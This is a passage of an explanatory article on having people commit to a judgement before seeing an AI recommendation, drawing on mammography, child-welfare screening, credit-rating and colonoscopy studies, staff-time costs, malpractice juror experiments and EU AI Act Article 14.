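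The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. This underreliance partly explains why sensitivity rose so little after an AI reading. The readers had so many false marks to dismiss that they may have become too quick to dismiss the correct ones.

Telling the second readers who had made the marks led them to correct more errors. Sossavi and colleagues define the correction rate as the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error by the first. It was 19.1% when the second readers knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). The test statistic fits 84 corrections in 440 readings against 60 in another 440, so these are probably percentages of all readings, including those in which the first reader had made no error. If so, the second readers corrected a much higher share of the actual errors.

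Knowing whether a mark came from the AI or a radiologist should help a sensible second reader weigh it. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, a mark from the AI multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.9 (0.836/0.285), while a mark from a radiologist multiplies them by 5.4. A second reader who can't tell the marks apart must treat them alike, giving the AI's too much weight and the radiologists' too little. The researchers had given all four second readers a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes, so the readers could use the label when it appeared.

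Sossavi and colleagues also report that, after adjusting for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the marks came from the AI. They take this to mean that second readers scrutinized the AI more closely, and see it as evidence against the usual worry about automation bias. But the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Some of its boxes contained only normal breast tissue, and others marked large benign calcifications. Second readers dismissed 63% of its marks on these calcifications, but only 21% of its false marks on benign masses. The comparison between known and hidden sources is more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned whether the source was known.

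The second readers never recorded an opinion before seeing the marks, so the study can't show how far the marks influenced them. A third condition, in which they read each mammogram unaided before the marks appeared, would have shown this. It would also have tested whether knowing the source of the marks still matters once a reader has formed her own judgement.

These percentages wouldn't apply to a real screening programme. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that in ordinary screening, assuming 0.6% of cases are cancer, their second readers would recall 208 of every 1,000 women after an AI reading and 168 after a human one. Radiologists in PRAIM recalled fewer than 40 per 1,000. Sossavi's second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the high proportion of cancers in the image set may have made them more suspicious than usual.

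### Testing the order in a working programme

Real screening avoids that distortion, but a trial comparing early and late reveals of the AI's output would have to be very large. The difference between them is probably smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, because radiologists receive the same output either way. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one PRAIM found between AI and no AI (6.7 against 5.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women), a trial would need about 97,000 women in each group. For a difference half that size, it would need about 400,000 in each.

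Researchers would need fewer women if they followed them for two years to learn which ones had cancer that the radiologists missed. Much of the uncertainty arises because one group may happen to contain more cancers than the other, and follow-up would let researchers compare the share of cancers found under each order. Suppose 7.5 women per 1,000 have cancer, and radiologists find 6.7 of those cancers with one order and 6.2 with the other. About 56,000 women in each group would be enough, far fewer than PRAIM enrolled.

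## Costs in organisations

Committing to a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation can take staff time on every case, even when the benefit is too small for most trials to detect. If a team handles 200 cases a day and this step adds 30 seconds to each, it takes 100 minutes of staff time a day, about a fifth of one person's eight-hour shift. Over 250 working days, that is about 417 hours.

The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the actual time depends on the work. The radiologists at Mars took about the same time in either order. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 57 seconds more per case when they answered first, though that difference could be due to chance. At 57 seconds per case, 200 cases would take an extra 190 minutes.

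If committing first makes one more decision in a hundred correct, which is about as much as most of the online experiments suggest, the team gets two more cases right each day and spends an extra 50 minutes for each. That is worthwhile if it catches a cancer that would have been missed, but too long for correcting a mislabelled comment. A manager should also compare this with other uses of the 100 minutes, such as having a colleague spend two minutes on each of the 50 most doubtful cases.

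### Using both stages on only some cases

An organisation can save time by putting fewer cases through both stages. In the table below, people spend 20 of the 30 seconds entering their first judgement and 10 returning to the case after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI disagrees with the person on 10% of cases, and 15% of cases are high-stakes.

| Cases that go through both stages | Extra time per day | Protection given up |
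|---|---|---|
| All | 100 minutes | None |
| Disagreements only | 70 minutes | A second look at errors the person and the AI share |
| High-stakes cases only | 15 minutes | Any protection on the other 170 cases |
| A random tenth | 10 minutes | Any protection on the other 180 cases |

Showing the AI's recommendation only when it disagrees with the person saves the least time, because the software can't detect a disagreement until the person has judged the case. It saves even less when the AI disagrees often. If the AI disagreed with the person on 60% of cases, the two-stage workflow would add 87 minutes.

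Restricting the procedure to high-stakes cases saves much more, but someone has to identify those cases before anyone examines them. In breast screening, the women with cancer can't be picked out until a radiologist reads their mammograms. If the AI does the sorting, a person asked to judge first learns from the request that the AI rated the case as serious. In the Mars study, the AI's flags also seemed to sway radiologists mainly on non-critical findings, so a clinic that required a first judgement only for critical findings might be spending its time where anchoring is weakest.

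Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a 2025 proposal to sort cases by complexity, so that AI may handle routine cases alone while radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones. This would save more time than any version of commit-then-reveal, but no one would catch the AI's mistakes on the cases it handles alone.

Having staff decide first on only a random sample of cases protects few cases, but it still measures how much they rely on the AI. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate and staff are right at first on 80% of the cases it gets wrong. Sampling twenty cases a day would produce about 400 cases a year in which staff were right at first and the AI was wrong. If staff switched to the AI's answer in 20% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 4 percentage points after a year and 14 after a month. The organisation therefore couldn't detect a change in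 behaviour quickly, and it would learn little about any one employee. The measurement also requires the organisation to find out the right answers eventually.

Choosing the cases at random also lets the organisation compare final decisions under the two arrangements, if the remaining cases use concurrent display. This is in effect a continuous trial on its own staff. Putting all high-stakes cases and a random tenth of the rest through both stages would take about 24 minutes a day.

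### What radiologists did when the AI disagreed

These sums assume that people use the AI's answer once they see it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments of a US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own judgement before considering the AI's, and the two differed in most cases.

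The chest radiologists, who looked for lung nodules on CT scans, took these disagreements seriously. They zoomed in on each place the AI had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. One radiologist examined three places that the AI had marked and he hadn't, then accepted two and rejected the third. These radiologists regularly changed their first judgements, and were more confident in the result even when they overruled the AI.

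The breast radiologists opened the AI's results too, but usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. Each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes per patient, and after years of seeing unexplained marks, they were convinced that the tool added little.

The third department estimated children's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Its radiologists compared the X-ray with reference images one year apart, while the AI gave answers such as 11 years 8 months without explaining them. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they could only look again at the same X-ray and the same textbook, and they rarely changed their answer.

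Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people investigate a disagreement with the AI when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other evidence to check it against. A CT scan gives them hundreds of slices to search, whereas a bone-age X-ray is a single image. Making people commit to a decision before they see the AI's recommendation creates none of these conditions. Two of the three departments therefore did the extra work of the second stage and got little from it.

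All three spent extra time even on simple cases. Radiologists usually ask a colleague for an opinion only when they are unsure, but the AI gave one on every case, and when it differed from the radiologist's own, the radiologist had to work out why. An average of 30 seconds could therefore come from many cases that take almost no extra time and a few that take several minutes.

The study doesn't show whether the chest radiologists made better diagnoses than the others. Lebovitz and colleagues lacked full information on what later happened to the patients, so the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss some of the AI's results. No department used concurrent display as a comparison, and the tools date from 2019 or earlier.

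### Call screeners and a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, that estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. A high enough removal score triggers a "mandatory" flag, and staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

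For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction and calculated what each score should have been.

Staff responded to the tool but didn't always follow it. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the referrals that should have had a mandatory flag, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They investigated 66% of the referrals that had a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

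Later decisions suggest staff were right to do so. When they investigated a referral in that range whose score was too low, the county opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for the others. The county's overview, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), explains that the score is hidden from investigators and later caseworkers, so it can't have directly influenced the decision to open a case. The county has in effect put an independent judgement after the AI-assisted one instead of before it.

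Accounts differ on when the screeners see the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe screeners deciding once they have the call, the family's records and the score. CAI, a technology company, says in *Predictive analytics in child welfare* that screeners get the score only after an initial assessment. Both could be true if screeners form an impression during the call. But De-Arteaga and colleagues had no first judgements to analyse, so they couldn't tell whether a screener had resisted a wrong score or never considered it.

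De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the screeners' access to the original records, which were often correct when the score was wrong. These screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior screeners in the county investigated more referrals than junior and temporary screeners when the referrals had the same characteristics and displayed scores. Experience is therefore associated with a different use of the score, though not necessarily a better one.

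Needing a supervisor's approval didn't stop staff from disagreeing with the tool in Allegheny County. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed 61% of its flags over two years and overrode the rest. Officials using RisCanvi in Catalonia work under a similar rule but almost never disagree with their tool. The tasks are different, but the contrast suggests that local habits and expectations matter as much as the approval rule. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with and observations of child-welfare workers who used the Allegheny score, reports that their reliance on it was shaped by organisational pressures and incentives, and by information they had about a family that the model lacked.

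### Keeping one's own credit rating

In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues studied a routine office task, rating companies' creditworthiness, but with students instead of employees. Over about two months, 257 business students in South Korea each rated 30 companies on a 20-step scale. They entered an estimate, saw the AI's rating, and could revise only after answering "yes" when asked whether they would accept the advice and change their estimate.

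The students said yes in 2,520 of 7,710 ratings, or about a third. They accepted 5 to 7 percentage points more often for each step of distance between the AI's rating and their own. But those who accepted moved a slightly smaller share of the distance when it was larger. The AI was more accurate than the students, and those who moved closer to its rating did better.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a person's own estimate remains a strong anchor. That fits research on human advisers. But no group saw the AI's rating first, so the experiments can't show that recording an estimate strengthened the anchor. The yes-or-no question may also have discouraged small revisions, since people had to declare that they were accepting the AI's advice.

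Half of the students also used a version of the AI that learned from their first estimates. If a bank's AI learned from its analysts in this way, the two could agree more often without either becoming more accurate, so a low rate of disagreement would be falsely reassuring.

### How the procedure decays

People can follow the steps of a commit-then-reveal workflow while ignoring its purpose. Researchers have observed some of the ways this happens, and others are only plausible.

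| Problem | Evidence | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Token first answers | Argued from people's incentives | Very short first stages and many untouched default answers |
| Looking ahead | Regulators and radiologists warn about it | First judgements that repeat the AI's mistakes |
| Ignoring the AI after the reveal | Observed in two departments at Urbanside | Final answers within seconds and almost no switching |
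| Managers rewarding speed | Heavy workloads observed, but the effect of speed targets only argued | Both stages getting shorter after a new target |

Users are tempted to enter a token first answer because the AI's answer is one click away. The Urbanside study found no sign of this in the chest and breast departments, where radiologists examined the images at length before opening the AI's results. But these radiologists were often explaining their reasoning to trainees, with a researcher in the room, and someone working alone at the end of a shift has less reason to be thorough.

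Experts handle easy cases quickly, so fast first judgements alone don't prove carelessness. Accuracy is a better test. If someone's first judgements become less accurate than their work without AI on cases of similar difficulty, they have probably stopped trying. Switch rates also help, because someone who enters anything to get past the first screen will then adopt the AI's answer nearly every time, whether it is right or wrong.

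At Urbanside, the bone-age software wrote the AI's answer into the report on a side monitor as soon as a radiologist opened the case. Lebovitz and colleagues report that the radiologists formed an opinion first, but only self-discipline kept the AI's answer from influencing it. Even in Everett and colleagues' trial, where physicians were told to answer first on every case, some didn't always do so.

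If people look at the AI's recommendation before recording their first judgements, those judgements should contain more of the AI's errors. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people working unaided made the AI's mistake on about a quarter of the pairs it got wrong. A rise from a quarter to a half in a workplace would be suspicious, though staff might also have learned from earlier cases to judge as the AI does. An analyst can check whether first judgements jump at the score where the AI's flag appears, since a glance at the flag would produce a jump at exactly that point and learned habits wouldn't. The analyst also needs judgements of the same cases from people who had no AI, because the radiologists at Mars showed an apparent jump even when they had committed first.

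Lebovitz and colleagues worry most that managers may believe vendors' claims that these tools save time, and press staff to spend less time on each case. The researchers expect that staff would then accept or ignore the AI without thinking. They observed the time pressure at Urbanside but not this chain of events, so it remains a prediction, though the breast department's experience makes it plausible.

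Logs become less informative once managers use them to judge staff. Someone who knows that managers notice very short reading times can leave the image open while answering email. An organisation will probably learn more by analysing the logs for a whole team and by occasionally testing people on old cases with known answers.

### A recorded disagreement in court

The same logs could become evidence in a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which people acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports in its blog post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 1,334 US adults took part. In the table, the figure for cancer when jurors knew the AI's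 error rate comes from AuntMinnie's trade-press report *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, and the other figures come from AZmed's post.

| What the jurors learned | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and they knew how often its alarms were false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

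A record showing that a radiologist overruled a correct AI finding is therefore a serious legal risk. In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the effect. This helped much less in the cancer case. Brown University also reports that when the AI had missed the bleed too, telling jurors how often its all-clear results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. So a hospital that records disagreements should also record its AI's error rates, measured on its own patients if possible.

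A follow-up study in *Nature Health* directly tested the effect of reading a scan before seeing the AI's result. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes two versions of a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist still saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it without the AI and then again with it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once.

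In an interview with the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), Bernstein called this a trade-off, because two readings take longer but reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were probably giving him credit for being careful. He could lose that credit in a real trial if, for example, the patient's lawyer showed from the log that the first reading took four seconds.

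The study also leaves out the case that could be worst for the radiologist, in which she correctly records a bleed, sees that the AI found none, and changes her answer to "normal". With commit-then-reveal, the log contains her original finding, so she can't say that she never saw the bleed, as she might with concurrent display. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues and by Kokje and colleagues show that people sometimes abandon right answers in this way, so it would be useful to know how jurors react.

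Disagreeing with an AI can also look unreasonable in treatment decisions. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave people a case in which a doctor consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose and the patient came to harm. They varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor followed its recommendation. Participants included German physicians as well as members of the public, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

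| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Different dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The AI's support improved the US public's judgments of the doctor by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians judged a non-standard dose much more leniently when the AI had recommended it, but the recommendation made little difference to the German public. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had earlier found the same US result with 2,000 adults.

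These experiments didn't vary when the doctor saw the advice, and rating a short story is very different from reaching a verdict. But they suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to end up agreeing with the AI, whatever she thought at first, so a log meant to discourage overreliance could increase it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to supply AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Those people must also be able to disregard or override the output.

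The article doesn't cover whether a person should judge the case before seeing the output. A commit step, a training course or an on-screen warning would each be a way to act on it. Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard, since training didn't protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial from the model's errors.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Their checks are independent of each other but not of the AI, because both people may know which match it proposed.

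Some products, such as the older FDA-approved mammography programs, have more explicit instructions to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation. Lebovitz and colleagues report that Urbanside's breast and chest departments adopted this order to follow regulatory guidelines.

### Keeping skills in practice

Supporters of committing first also claim that it preserves people's skills, because they still examine every case unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the concern about losing skills. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the live video during a colonoscopy. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

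Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced, so the risk isn't confined to trainees.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over those months, such as in workload or the mix of patients, could explain part of the drop. The study also can't show whether doctors lost skill or made less effort. Doctors who are used to having help may search less carefully on days without it, and they might recover quickly if the AI were permanently removed.

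The study also did not test committing first as a remedy. This would be awkward in colonoscopy, because the doctor can't easily record a judgement about each stretch of bowel and then go back for the AI's view once the camera has moved on. A clinic could instead reserve some whole procedures for unaided work, like the random sample described above, though the doctors at the Polish centres were already doing some procedures without AI and their detection rate in those still fell.

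Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation is more practical with still images and written cases, and there is some reason to expect it to help. Green and Chen's participants became better at predicting risk unaided, but they were beginners. Experts may have less to learn from the AI, and people who enter only a token first answer get no practice.

Trainees are most at risk. Gleeson and colleagues point out that software used as a second reader can correct trainees without their understanding why, especially if supervisors spend the time it saves on other work. They warn that the damage could take years to appear and might by then be irreversible.

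To test whether deciding first preserves skill, researchers would have to randomly assign staff to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, to see the answer along with the case, or to work without AI. After several months, everyone would take the same test without AI. The researchers should announce the test in advance and pay for accuracy, so that a low score reflects lost skill rather than a lack of effort.
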